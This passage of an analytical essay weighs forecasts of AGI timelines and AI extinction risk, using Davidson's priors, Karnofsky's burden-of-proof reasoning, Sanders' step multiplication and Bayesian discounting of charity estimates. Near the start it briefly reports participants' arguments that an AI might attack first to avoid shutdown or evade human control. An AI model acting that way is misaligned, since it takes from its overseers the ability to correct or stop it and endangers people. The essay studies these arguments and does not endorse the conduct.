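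Learning that AGI would arrive by 2070 would thus roughly quadruple the typical superforecaster's estimate of the risk, but the experts' estimate would still be about six times as high. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what would happen after AGI arrived. If AGI arrived in 2030 instead of 2070, both estimates might be higher still, since something would have more years to go wrong before 2100. When the survey extended the deadline for extinction to 2200, the superforecasters' median rose to 3% and the experts' to 7%.

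The written explanations that Hadshar summarises contain much of this disagreement. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that governments would not let it control critical systems. Worried participants replied that companies would hand over control because doing so would be much more efficient, that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once. Two people could have correctly predicted every score on a mathematics test and still disagree about all of these points.

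Accuracy about near events can sometimes be a good reason to trust a forecast about distant ones. The critic who compared AI forecasters to a poker player ignorant of the rules sets out what would make it so:

1. The forecasters are well calibrated on near-term questions.
2. We understand how they reach their forecasts, and why that way of thinking tracks the causes of near-term events.
3. We have reason to believe that similar causes will drive the distant events.

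People trust that rain will wet the pavement next year because they have seen it happen many times and know why it happens. The observations would be less convincing without any explanation.

Forecasts of AI test scores might come close to meeting these conditions over a few years. Metaculus forecasts have generally been well calibrated on clear, short-term questions, though forecasters have often been too cautious about AI. Forecasters also have a plausible method, which is to extend past trends. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI performance has improved fairly regularly as developers have used more computing power and data, so the method relies on factors that affect the scores. It could still fail if the trend broke, or if developers trained their systems on the test questions.

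The third condition is hardest to meet for forecasts of extinction. AI test scores rise mostly for technical and commercial reasons. Extinction would also depend on what an AI tried to do, how much control people had given it, whether anyone noticed the danger in time, and whether some people could survive an attack. A forecaster might understand some of these things very well, but her record of predicting test scores is no evidence that she does. She could build a more relevant record by predicting how often AI systems evade human control, how quickly companies notice, and what the companies then do. She would still have to rely on argument to estimate how likely such a failure is to kill everyone.

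## Does a claim about a transformative technology start out improbable?

When a track record cannot settle a forecast, people often rely on how likely the claim sounded before they heard the arguments for it. Karnofsky writes that forecasts of transformative AI first struck him as too wild to accept without very good arguments. In 2021 he tried to work out what could justify that reaction and ended up disagreeing with it.

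He used "transformative AI" mainly to mean systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of it at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-chief executive, had produced several of the reports he relied on.

Karnofsky suggests that when people find no flaw in an argument but still think its conclusion too wild, they usually have in mind a simple view of the subject that makes the conclusion unlikely. For example, colleges have thrived for hundreds of years, so a forecast that they will be obsolete in ten has a low prior, and the forecaster has to explain what makes the next decade different. On this account, the burden of proof is the evidence needed to raise the prior to the probability the forecaster claims. Its size depends on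 which simple view one starts from, and Karnofsky looks mainly at four: the number of centuries in history, the short history of AI research, the record of economic growth and the record of AI hype.

### Counting centuries

Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the "most important century", in one sense or another, at 15% to 30%. He thinks that if transformative AI arrives this century, there is at least an even chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least an even chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation that spans the galaxy for billions of years. Multiplying a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century by a half, and by a half again, gives about 17%, which is within his range.

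The obvious objection is that only one century can be the most important. People have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If their future is as long as their past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky says that the paper *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* argues along these general lines, and that the argument is close to his biggest source of hesitation.

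Karnofsky replies that our century is not a random draw. If billions of years lie ahead, we live near the beginning, before any civilisation has spread across the galaxy. If one starts to spread at some point in the next 100,000 years, the chance that it starts in any given century is, on average, 1 in 1,000. He concedes that this is still about 100 times lower than the probability he claims.

He adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that growth at the present rate cannot continue for more than about another 80 centuries. These facts could raise the prior a great deal. If the most important century must fall in the era of fast growth, which can contain only about 82 centuries, the average chance for a century in that era is at least 1 in 82. But a sceptic can reply that the most important century could fall outside that era,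 since a decisive war could come in a century of slow growth. Anyone who uses fast growth to justify a higher prior also cannot use it again as evidence to overcome that prior.

Karnofsky is also suspicious of any way of reasoning that would reliably lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they don't. A prior of 1 in 1,000 would mislead those people at first, but it would serve people in the other 999 centuries well, so this isn't a flaw in the prior itself. It becomes a flaw if people who hold the prior refuse to let any evidence change their minds.

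AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did without making this the most important century, because something bigger might follow. The number of centuries is therefore a poor guide to whether transformative AI will arrive by 2060.

### Decades of failure

Another reason for scepticism is that researchers have tried to build human-level AI for decades without success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks how much that failure should count. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Every year she learns how much effort researchers have put in and whether they have built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

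Suppose that each year of research has the same unknown chance of success. She starts with a guess of 1/(1 + *b*) for the first year, where a larger *b* means that she expects the problem to be harder. Each failure makes her a little more pessimistic, and after *n* failed years she puts the chance for the next year at 1/(*b* + *n* + 1). The chance that the next year fails too is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). To find the chance that *m* more years all fail, she multiplies *m* such fractions. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*). The chance of success within *m* years is therefore

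*m*/(*b* + *n* + *m*).

Davidson's central guess for the first year is 1 in 300, so *b* is 299. By 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years, and 16 years remained until 2036:

16/(299 + 64 + 16) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. A year later, with 65 failures and 15 years left, the answer is still about 4%.

The 64 years of failure make little difference. Without them, the formula would give 16/(299 + 16), or about 5%. A person who starts with *b* = 299 thinks there is only an even chance of success within 299 years, so 64 years without success hardly surprise her. Five thousand years of equally serious but unsuccessful effort would reduce the chance to 0.3%.

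The choice of *b* matters far more. The formula generalises a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. That start gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies that people in 1956 should have been 91% sure of AGI within ten years. Davidson rejects it because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and he looks for a better starting point in several reference classes. The 11 major scientific advances he lists took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. If only two past developments have transformed work and society as much as AGI would, the first-year chance should be below 1 in 130.

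Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 9% by 2036, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. His list of advances also leaves out the fields that failed, which is one reason his central guess is lower than the 75-year median suggests.

A reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, commented that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone to give it a probability, and called the prior "useless". But *b* is also the number of years within which a person expects an even chance of success. Someone who cannot picture a first trial can therefore choose *b* by estimating how long such projects take, though the estimate will still be a guess.

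The formula can also make almost anything look possible. If alchemists had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the philosopher's stone in their first year and then failed for 2,000 years, the formula would still give them about a 0.13% chance of finding it in the next 16, which seems far too high. Davidson answers that one should start with a high probability that the philosopher's stone is impossible. AGI is different because most experts consider it feasible, and human beings prove that general intelligence can exist. This answer is reasonable, but it distinguishes AGI from alchemy by a judgement of feasibility that does not come from the formula.

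### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so a year is a crude unit of effort. In a second version of the calculation, Davidson counts the total number of years that all AI researchers have worked, and treats each 1% increase in that total as one attempt. The number of researchers in the United States has grown by an average of 4.3% a year across all fields. Counts of published papers suggest about 11% a year for AI. At that rate, each year of AI research includes about as many attempts as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 failed years then count as about 159, and the next 16 as about 40:

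40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 0.08.

The numbers of failures and remaining attempts have increased by the same factor, while *b* has stayed the same, so the probability roughly doubles to 8%.

A third version counts the computing power used for the largest AI system. The language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall by a factor of 100 by 2036, and that the most expensive training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion by then. Because computing power was growing quickly, this version includes many more attempts before 2036 and gives a probability of about 15%.

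He first gives each version a weight of 30%, with the last 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifts weight away from the versions that had given AGI by 2020 a higher probability. This produces an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. His central estimates for later dates are about 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The increase from 4% to 8% depends on the assumption that more researchers and bigger computers bring AGI closer. Someone who thinks the field is on the wrong track has little reason to accept that assumption.

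### Growth and hype

The economic argument against transformative AI is that it would require the world to change much faster than it has so far. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for over two centuries, and at 3% it doubles about every 23 years. The kind of AI Karnofsky describes might make it double every year. Growth in the most developed countries shows no sign of speeding up, and he accepts this as a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

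Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy analysis, though not as his main forecast, that extrapolates this acceleration and arrives at "explosive" growth, above 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. A critic could reply that earlier doublings of the economy generally brought faster growth, but since the mid-1960s the economy has doubled about three times while its annual growth rate has roughly halved. People can therefore get a low prior from the last 60 or 200 years and a much higher one from the last 10,000, and the growth figures alone do not show which period to use.

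Karnofsky argues that one period of excessive optimism about AI is little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on careful estimates today. He is responding to the complaint that enthusiasts have always believed AI to be just around the corner. The review of past forecasts he relies on found that hopes for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow purposes.

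A long series of false alarms about AGI would be a reason to ignore the next enthusiast's forecast, but not much of a reason to lower one's credence in AGI, because the prior already accounts for the years without it.

### How much evidence is enough?

The Bayes factor needed to move from the prior to the claimed probability measures the burden of proof. It equals the claimed odds divided by the prior odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Davidson's 13% probability of AGI by 2060 means odds of 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15, and Karnofsky's 50% means odds of 1. Moving from 13% to 50% therefore requires a Bayes factor of about 7, which means evidence about seven times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2060 as if it will not.

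| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's estimate | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | more than 1.3 |
| AGI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 7 |
| AGI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |
| Most important century | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 176 |
| Most important century | 1 in 10 million | 15% | 1.8 million |

Coin tosses give a sense of these numbers. If a coin is either fair or two-headed, each toss that lands heads doubles the odds that it is two-headed. A Bayes factor of 7 takes three heads in a row, a factor of 176 takes eight, and a factor of 1.8 million takes 21.

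Karnofsky concludes that forecasts of AGI do not face an enormous burden of proof, which is right if one accepts Davidson's central figures. But Davidson's plausible range for the probability of AGI by 2060 runs from about 3% to 25%. Reaching 50% takes a Bayes factor of 32 from a prior of 3%, and a Bayes factor of 3 from a prior of 25%, so the burden depends on the choice of prior. A critic who demands extraordinary evidence is assuming an extraordinarily low prior, and that assumption needs its own defence.

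It is less clear that Karnofsky has the evidence to meet even a modest burden. His other main sources were a survey of AI researchers and an estimate of the computing power needed for transformative AI, based on comparisons with the brain and evolution. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco fitted curves to these two forecasts and Davidson's, and got probabilities between 11% and 42% for transformative AI by 2060, all below Karnofsky's 50%. They still thought his figure reasonable, partly because they had fitted the curves to forecasts for 2036 and 2100, so the curves were less accurate for the years between. But they advised him to explain how he had weighed his sources.

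One of their methods gave Davidson's forecast only 5% of the weight in an average of the three. That average treats the prior as one more forecast. By Karnofsky's own account, the reasoning starts from the prior, and the other evidence has to multiply its odds by 7. In his essay on the burden of proof, he leaves most of that evidence to later posts and gives no Bayes factor for it.

### Precedent as the default

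Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI with several high finishes in forecasting contests, puts the burden of proof on people who predict a break with precedent. He argues that nobody has built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, and that no supply chain has been automated so completely that it could sustain itself without people. In his view, sceptics can point to this record, while people who worry about AI must give a compelling reason why the future will be different. He suggests this may be why worried people rely so much on theoretical arguments with many steps.

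The fact that something has never happened is good evidence that it is improbable only if it could have happened. Davidson starts his count in 1956 because earlier years without AGI provide little evidence about the chance of success once people were seriously trying. By the same reasoning, the count for "an AI far more capable than people kills everyone" starts when such an AI exists. None exists yet, so *n* is zero, and humanity's survival over past centuries is almost no evidence about how dangerous such an AI would be.

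Sceptics can appeal to the broader record, in which no technology has wiped out humanity, but this leaves open Scott Alexander's question of how much more dangerous AI is than an average technology. The lack of precedent is an even weaker argument that AGI will not arrive, because every invention lacked a precedent until somebody made it.

### Multiplying the steps

Sanders also argues in detail for a low probability. He and Ari Allyn-Feuer estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less. They assigned probabilities to five necessary developments, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. Researchers would have to find the algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). Running the equivalent of one human worker would have to cost less than $25 an hour (16%). Companies would have to build cheap, capable robots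 (60%) and produce enough chips and electricity (46%). The product is about 1%. They then estimated a 38% chance that progress would not be derailed by regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics or economic depression, which lowered the final figure to 0.4%.

They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. Ten steps at 58% each would give about the same result as theirs, while ten at 80% would give 11%. Success with the early steps should also make the later ones more likely. If AI could already learn most jobs, it could help design robots and chip factories, and investors would be eager to pay for them. Sanders says their estimates allow for this, and that people can reasonably disagree about how much faster progress would become.

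Like Nielsen's formula for the Singularity, the calculation gives too low an answer if there are other routes to the same result. When a commenter raised scenarios it had left out, Sanders agreed that including them was "very reasonable" and would give much higher numbers.

Another critic objected to the allowance for disruptions, arguing that if the first five steps were completed only shortly before 2043, a war or pandemic would have little time to interfere. Sanders replied that the disruptions would come earlier, in a world otherwise on course for success. That answers the point about timing, but a war that delayed progress by three years would not prevent success by 2043 if the work had been five years ahead of schedule.

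Davidson gives an extreme example of how treating steps as independent can go wrong. Suppose that AGI needs three more breakthroughs and that researchers have sought each of them since 1956. With Laplace's starting point of 50%, each has a 20% chance of success by 2036, so the chance that all three succeed is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If researchers had already solved 997 similar problems, most people would be more optimistic about the last three. The calculation would still give 0.8%, because it treats success on one problem as no evidence about the others.

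Having many parts does not by itself make a project unlikely to succeed in the near future. Davidson also modelled AGI as two separate tasks, while keeping the chance of success in the first century of research at 25%. When he assumed only that at least one task was unfinished in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%. Requiring two tasks makes early success less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

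The deadline matters at least as much as the method. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer put the chance of the same event at 41% by 2100, about twice Davidson's figure for AGI by that date. Their 0.4% estimate was for the next two decades, so anyone who quotes it as the view that transformative AI is a fantasy is ignoring the deadline.

### Trends as the default

Some people who expect AGI soon use the argument from precedent against skeptics. By 1995, engineers had been doubling the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. A chip with thousands of times as many transistors would have been unprecedented, but it would also have continued the trend. If whoever predicts a break with precedent has to prove it, the burden falls on the optimist when precedent means the number of transistors, and on the pessimist when it means the rate of growth.

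Trends also end. Engineers cannot make transistors smaller than atoms, so anyone who expected Moore's law to continue forever would need a strong argument. A steady trend is a sensible default only for the quantity people have measured, and only while no known limit is close enough to stop it.

Developments up to late 2026 make counting failed years look like a less reasonable default for AI. Davidson deliberately ignored all evidence about what AI systems could do. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%. AGI had still not arrived when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the forecasts in 2026, but AI systems had done better on tests than most forecasters expected. Someone who counted only failed years would have grown more sceptical despite this progress.

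Sanders once argued that AI companies' spending and valuations were far lower than they would be if people took transformative AGI seriously. A 10% chance of capturing 10% of the gains from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion. Investment in AI has grown enormously since then, and by his reasoning this growth is some evidence that AGI is closer.

For test scores, continued improvement is now the better default, and anyone who predicts a sudden halt should say what will cause it. But this default doesn't extend to the arrival of AGI. Someone who once gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving within a decade, and now gives it 50%, needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 49. Rising scores would provide that only if they were 49 times as likely when AGI is within a decade as when it is further off. Sceptics doubt this, because they think AI systems can pass very hard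 tests while lacking something essential to general intelligence.

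## How far should an untested estimate be discounted?

Donors face this dispute when one charity can show modest results and another claims enormous ones on thin evidence. In 2013 Peter Hurford, who now writes as Peter Wildeford, argued that donors should prefer the charity with proven results. He agreed that the far future matters more than anything else and that people can influence it, but he did not think anyone knew how to do so reliably. He decided to go back to giving to the charities that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, looks for charities that do the most good per dollar.

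### The case for proven causes

Hurford's main evidence was how far impressive estimates had shrunk once somebody checked them. An early estimate was that treating people with parasitic worms cost $3.41 per year of healthy life. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets behind it and arrived at $326.43, about 96 times as much. GiveWell had also once estimated that the charity VillageReach saved a life for less than $1,000, but ended up unsure whether the charity had any effect. After GiveWell found major problems in one of the best-known sources of such figures, its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* questioned how useful formal estimates of this kind can be. Hurford expected estimates for speculative causes to hold up even worse, because these programmes already existed and people could measure their effects.

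The effect of a correction depends on the size of the original claim. If a charity claims to be 10 times as good as its rivals and its estimate is 96 times too high, it is actually worse than they are, whereas one that claims to be 10,000 times as good would still be about 100 times as good after the same correction. Hurford's examples are a good reason to discount untested estimates, but they don't show how large the discount should be.

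He also doubted that experts could supply better estimates. The psychologist James Shanteau had found that experts perform well when they judge stable things and get feedback, and badly when they predict behaviour in changing conditions without feedback. A reader who had studied expert predictions of when AI would arrive agreed that they were nearly worthless, but thought other conclusions about AI were more solid. The reader pointed out that forecasters had failed to predict the iPhone, yet it still faced copying and competition, as any economist would expect. Similarly, people might know something about how advanced AI would behave even if they can't say when it will arrive.

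According to Hurford, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control make people overrate speculative causes, while a dislike of unknown odds and a habit of dismissing whatever sounds absurd make people underrate them. He expected the net effect to favour speculative causes, because they offer little feedback to correct mistakes. But a lack of feedback also leaves undue pessimism uncorrected. Readers objected that hardly anyone was funding work on existential risk, which would be odd if human psychology favoured it. He replied that he was referring to its high status among effective altruists and LessWrong users.

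Hurford illustrated what still bothered him with a lottery ticket that costs $2 and might win $100. The buyer knows only that the chance of winning is somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. On average, she would lose $1.33 at the lowest chance and gain $8 at the highest. Hurford found the bet uninviting. But if the buyer considers every probability in the range equally likely, the ticket's expected payout is $5.33, so she should buy it. If she instead judges each option by its worst expected result, like the cautious bettor in Elga's example, she should refuse.

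One reader suggested a different reason to refuse, that lottery sellers set the odds to make money from buyers. Another agreed and thought shares in an untested start-up would be a fairer comparison. Some of that suspicion may still be appropriate for charities, since they choose which figures to publish. The more serious difficulty is that Hurford's buyer knows the chance is at least 1 in 150, while a donor to a speculative cause has no such guarantee. If the chance of success could be one in a billion, she can't work out what her donation is worth until she decides how seriously to take that possibility.

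Some advocates say that their project would be worthwhile even if their estimate were 1,000 times too high. Hurford answered with an example from the forecaster Nate Silver. As a precaution, the rating agency Moody's had increased its estimated default probability for its safest class of securities by 50%. Defaults were about 200 times as likely as the rating agencies had claimed. A safety margin is itself an estimate, and people can easily make it too small if they don't know how their model might fail.

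Hurford made an exception for spending to learn, since the information gained can make it worthwhile. He thought good opportunities to do this were rare, because few promising organisations measured their results well enough for a donor to learn much from funding them.

Wildeford later shifted his focus to AI. In *AMA* (2023), an online question-and-answer session, he said he was concentrating on it because he saw it as an urgent and large threat, even compared with other existential risks. He also said that he felt "a lot of cluelessness" about how to compare causes. *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists him as head of policy at the AI Policy Network and one of the top 20 forecasters on Metaculus. His view of the threat explains why he works on AI, but it isn't an answer to his earlier argument about unreliable estimates.

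### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Karnofsky had already proposed a way to calculate the discount, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was criticising donors who multiply a few rough guesses together and treat the result as the expected value of a donation. His simplest example compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one more, despite its lower average.

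The website BeerAdvocate had a formula for this problem. It ranked each beer as if the beer had received ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. If the restaurants were beers, the new one would score

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 ≈ 3.97,

and the old one about 4.70. The ten extra reviews are a prior, and they matter less as real reviews accumulate. Karnofsky notes that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten instead of one or 100, and he believed that its rankings had changed dramatically when it changed the number.

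Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for him. Let *m* be the middle of the prior and *s* its spread, measured as a standard deviation. Let *x* be the new estimate and *e* the typical size of its error. If both the prior and the error follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the discounted estimate is

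(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

The discounted estimate is an average of the prior and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its spread). Doubling an estimate's typical error cuts its weight to a quarter.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Call the good that a typical charity does with a dollar 1×, and count in powers of ten, so that 10× becomes 1 and 1,000× becomes 3. Suppose that a donor's prior has a middle of 0 and a spread of 0.5, which means she expects about 95% of charities to fall between a tenth of 1× and 10×. An untested project claims 1,000×, with a typical error of 1.5. Its weight is 1/1.5², or about 0.44, against 4 for the prior, so the discounted estimate is

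3 × 0.44/4.44 ≈ 0.3,

or about 2×. A tested charity claims 10×, with a typical error of only 0.25. Its weight is 16, and its discounted estimate is about 6×.

These figures are midpoints on a scale of powers of ten, but the donor needs means. The mean is higher because an effect ten times larger than expected adds more than one ten times smaller takes away. If a project is equally likely to achieve 0.2× or 20×, the midpoint is 2× but the mean is about 10×. The table gives the midpoint and the mean for the original prior and for a wider one.

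| Spread of the prior | Untested claim of 1,000×: mean (midpoint) | Tested claim of 10×: mean (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6× (2.0×) | 7× (6.3×) |
| 1 | 52× (8.4×) | 10× (8.7×) |

The tested charity is about twice as good in expectation with the narrow prior, but the untested project is about five times as good with the wide one, although nobody has learned anything new about either. The midpoints in the second row hardly differ, so the untested project has only about an even chance of doing more good than the tested charity. Nearly three-quarters of its expected 52× comes from a one-in-ten chance that its true effect is above 100×.

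This method treats the burden of proof as a matter of degree, so even weak evidence for an extravagant claim counts for something, and better evidence counts for more. If two more teams independently arrived at 1,000× with equally rough methods, the project's mean under the narrow prior would rise from 3.6× to about 9×, and the project would overtake the tested charity. If all three teams had copied the same mistaken assumption, the extra estimates would add almost nothing. Karnofsky's own rule of thumb was "the more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require".

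But the result depends mostly on the width of the prior. Only about one charity in a billion actually achieves 1,000× under the narrow prior, compared with about 1 in 740 under the wide one. A donor who picks the narrow prior has therefore almost ruled out the claim before she looks at the evidence. In this example the ranking changes at a spread of just under 0.7, and it would be hard to prove that 0.6 is more reasonable than 0.8.

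In a dispute between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a commenter named David Barry showed how much the spread mattered. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that only the best 5% of such charities were that good. If the middle 95% differed by no more than a factor of ten, a typical charity would save a life for about $260, but if they differed by a factor of 10,000, the cost would be about $4,500. In his calculation a wider spread makes the typical charity look worse, whereas in the example above it helps the untested project. Anyone who recommends a wide prior therefore has to say what else stays fixed.

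### Where should the prior come from?

In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), Steven Kaas argued that only an extreme prior could make Karnofsky's method rule out the best work on existential risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid for the essay and so had an interest in its conclusion, but readers can check the arguments.

One argument against a narrow prior is that it would have failed in the past. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's point that vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich countries. Under the narrow prior in the illustration, only about one charity in 30,000 should be 100 times as good as the typical one. Someone who held that prior would have rejected good evidence for vaccination along with bad evidence for other things. This is a strong reason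 to widen a prior that covers every charity. It matters less when a donor compares an untested project with other charities in poor countries, because vaccination is then much closer to the typical case. Karnofsky himself said that reference classes are debatable and that he could not usefully state the right prior for a charity.

Kaas also warns against counting a prior twice. The formula treats an estimate like a reading from an imperfect instrument, which doesn't take typical charities into account. But a person may already have lowered their estimate because it seemed too good to be true. A listener who has the same prior and lowers the estimate again ends up too sceptical.

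Hubinger's p(doom), a 10% chance of extinction, was a credence that presumably already allowed for how unusual extinction would be. A listener should not simply average it with her own prior as if it were a measurement. She needs to know his starting point and how far his evidence moved him from it, and the percentage alone doesn't tell her either. She can still discount his figure if she thinks he started too high or misjudged the evidence.

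A person can count her doubts twice even when she makes all the estimates herself. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* considers two actions, each with an estimated 50% chance of success, but with much shakier reasoning behind one of the estimates. It argues that people should hesitate more over the shakier one, even after adjusting the estimate for uncertainty. That is sensible if they suspect the adjustment was too small, as it often is. But if the 50% already fully accounts for the shaky reasoning, hesitating further would penalise the action twice for the same doubt.

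Karnofsky did not want donors to apply his formula mechanically. He thought an explicit prior usually omits much of what a person knows, and that he would do better to state an intuition openly and let other people criticise it. XiXiDu, by contrast, had asked a year earlier for a formula that outsiders could check. Admitting an intuition is more honest than presenting a spurious calculation, but an outsider who disagrees with the intuition can do little more than report a different one.

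He also agreed with the title of Kaas's essay. In his view, the possibility of a vast benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor proves that it is a good one. By 2016 he had become more concerned about the risks of AI. He had first guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry and hadn't bothered to explain them, but he changed his view partly as he got to know AI researchers better.

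### The optimizer's curse

Even if nobody exaggerates, the option with the best estimate is probably not as good as it looks. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten charities all do 10 units of good per dollar, and evaluators' estimates are typically wrong by 5 units in either direction. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the ten will be about 18. A donor who picks that charity will be disappointed, because she has selected for lucky errors as well as merit. With 100 such charities, the highest estimate will be about 22 or 23.

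The curse favours speculative causes when their estimates are rougher. Suppose ten tested charities and ten speculative ones all do 10 units of good, but estimates are typically wrong by 1 unit for the tested charities and by 10 for the speculative ones. The highest estimate will be about 11.5 units among the tested charities and about 25 among the speculative ones. A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate will nearly always choose a speculative one, although it does no more good than the others.

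Donors can also make this mistake when they compare charities informally. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) describes someone who compares her informal impressions of different groups' cost-effectiveness. She is still choosing the best of several uncertain estimates. The essay cites Karnofsky's adjustment and a similar proposal by Luke Muehlhauser as earlier answers to the problem. Such an adjustment lowers rough estimates more than precise ones. If all the estimates are equally rough and share the same prior, it leaves their order unchanged and only reduces how much the donor should expect.

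The same effect applies to forecasts of danger. If an official reads estimates for 50 possible catastrophes and focuses on the worst, that estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Journalists make a similar selection when they quote the most alarming of many forecasters. The effect doesn't apply to a forecast the reader would have looked at regardless of its result, so it matters how she came across the number.

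### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

The discount matters most when a claimed payoff is so large that it could outweigh almost any doubt. In Pascal's wager, the classic case, belief in God has infinite expected value if there is any chance that God exists and rewards believers with eternal happiness.

"Pascal's mugging" uses only finite stakes. A stranger asks a man for $5 and threatens to harm 10²⁰ people by magic if he refuses. The man puts the chance that the threat is real at one in 10¹⁵. Refusing would then harm 100,000 people in expectation, so he should apparently pay. If he lowers his credence to one in 10³⁰, the stranger can restore the same expected harm by adding 15 zeros to the number of victims. The stranger can keep adding zeros, so a man who follows naive expected value will end up paying unless his credence falls at least as fast as the threat grows.

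Under Karnofsky's formula it does. Suppose the prior has a middle of 0 and a spread of 1, and someone claims that an action has value *X*, with a typical error that is also *X*. The discounted value is

*X*/(*X*² + 1).

Bigger threats count for less, so a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Karnofsky contrasts this with assuming that a claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless. That seems cautious, but it values the claim at 0.0001*X*, so a claim of a million would still be worth 100.

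This solution depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution, the probability of extreme values falls much faster than their size grows. The philosopher Toby Ord commented that this is the wrong distribution for a mugging. Kaas tries one that makes extreme values more likely. Under it, a charity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and a one in a million chance of saving at least 100,000. The larger claim promises 100 times the benefit but is 1,000 times less likely, so its expected benefit before any evidence is a tenth as large, a gap that ordinary evidence could close. If it were only ten times less likely, it would have the higher expected benefit, and the mugger could win by naming an ever bigger number.

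Karnofsky would reject a prior that implies the man should pay the mugger, because of its strange consequences. Kaas replies that people should get their probabilities from a model of the world and not from the decisions they would like to make. That is a fair objection, although a prior that implies paying every stranger who invents a large enough threat may well be a poor model of strangers. Kaas lists other ways to avoid that conclusion. One is to cap how much any outcome can matter. If nothing could be more than a trillion times as bad for the man as losing $5, he can ignore any threat with a probability below one in a trillion. Another comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who observes that very few people can ever decide the fate of vast numbers of others. Like the argument from the number of centuries, this makes the mugger's claim less probable the more victims he names.

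### Is 1% a tiny probability?

Most people who worry about AI deny that they are asking anyone to accept such a bargain. Dylan Matthews argued that nobody understands the risks well enough to tell whether a charity reduces the chance of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ or by a far smaller amount. Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that arguments resting on such tiny probabilities are philosophically shaky, but that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on them and seldom uses them. Its members usually put the risk at 1% or more, and people take ordinary precautions against much smaller risks.

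A 1% chance of catastrophe is different from a 1% chance that a donation prevents one. Suppose donors spend $1 billion on safety research and this reduces the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation pays for a millionth of the work, so its share of the reduction is 1 in 100 million. Kaas points out that political campaigns and medical research are similar, because each contribution has a tiny effect on a result that matters to many people. Few would call a request for a donation to cancer research a mugging. But the comparison assumes that the whole $1 billion has a substantial effect, and in medical research, past cures support that assumption.

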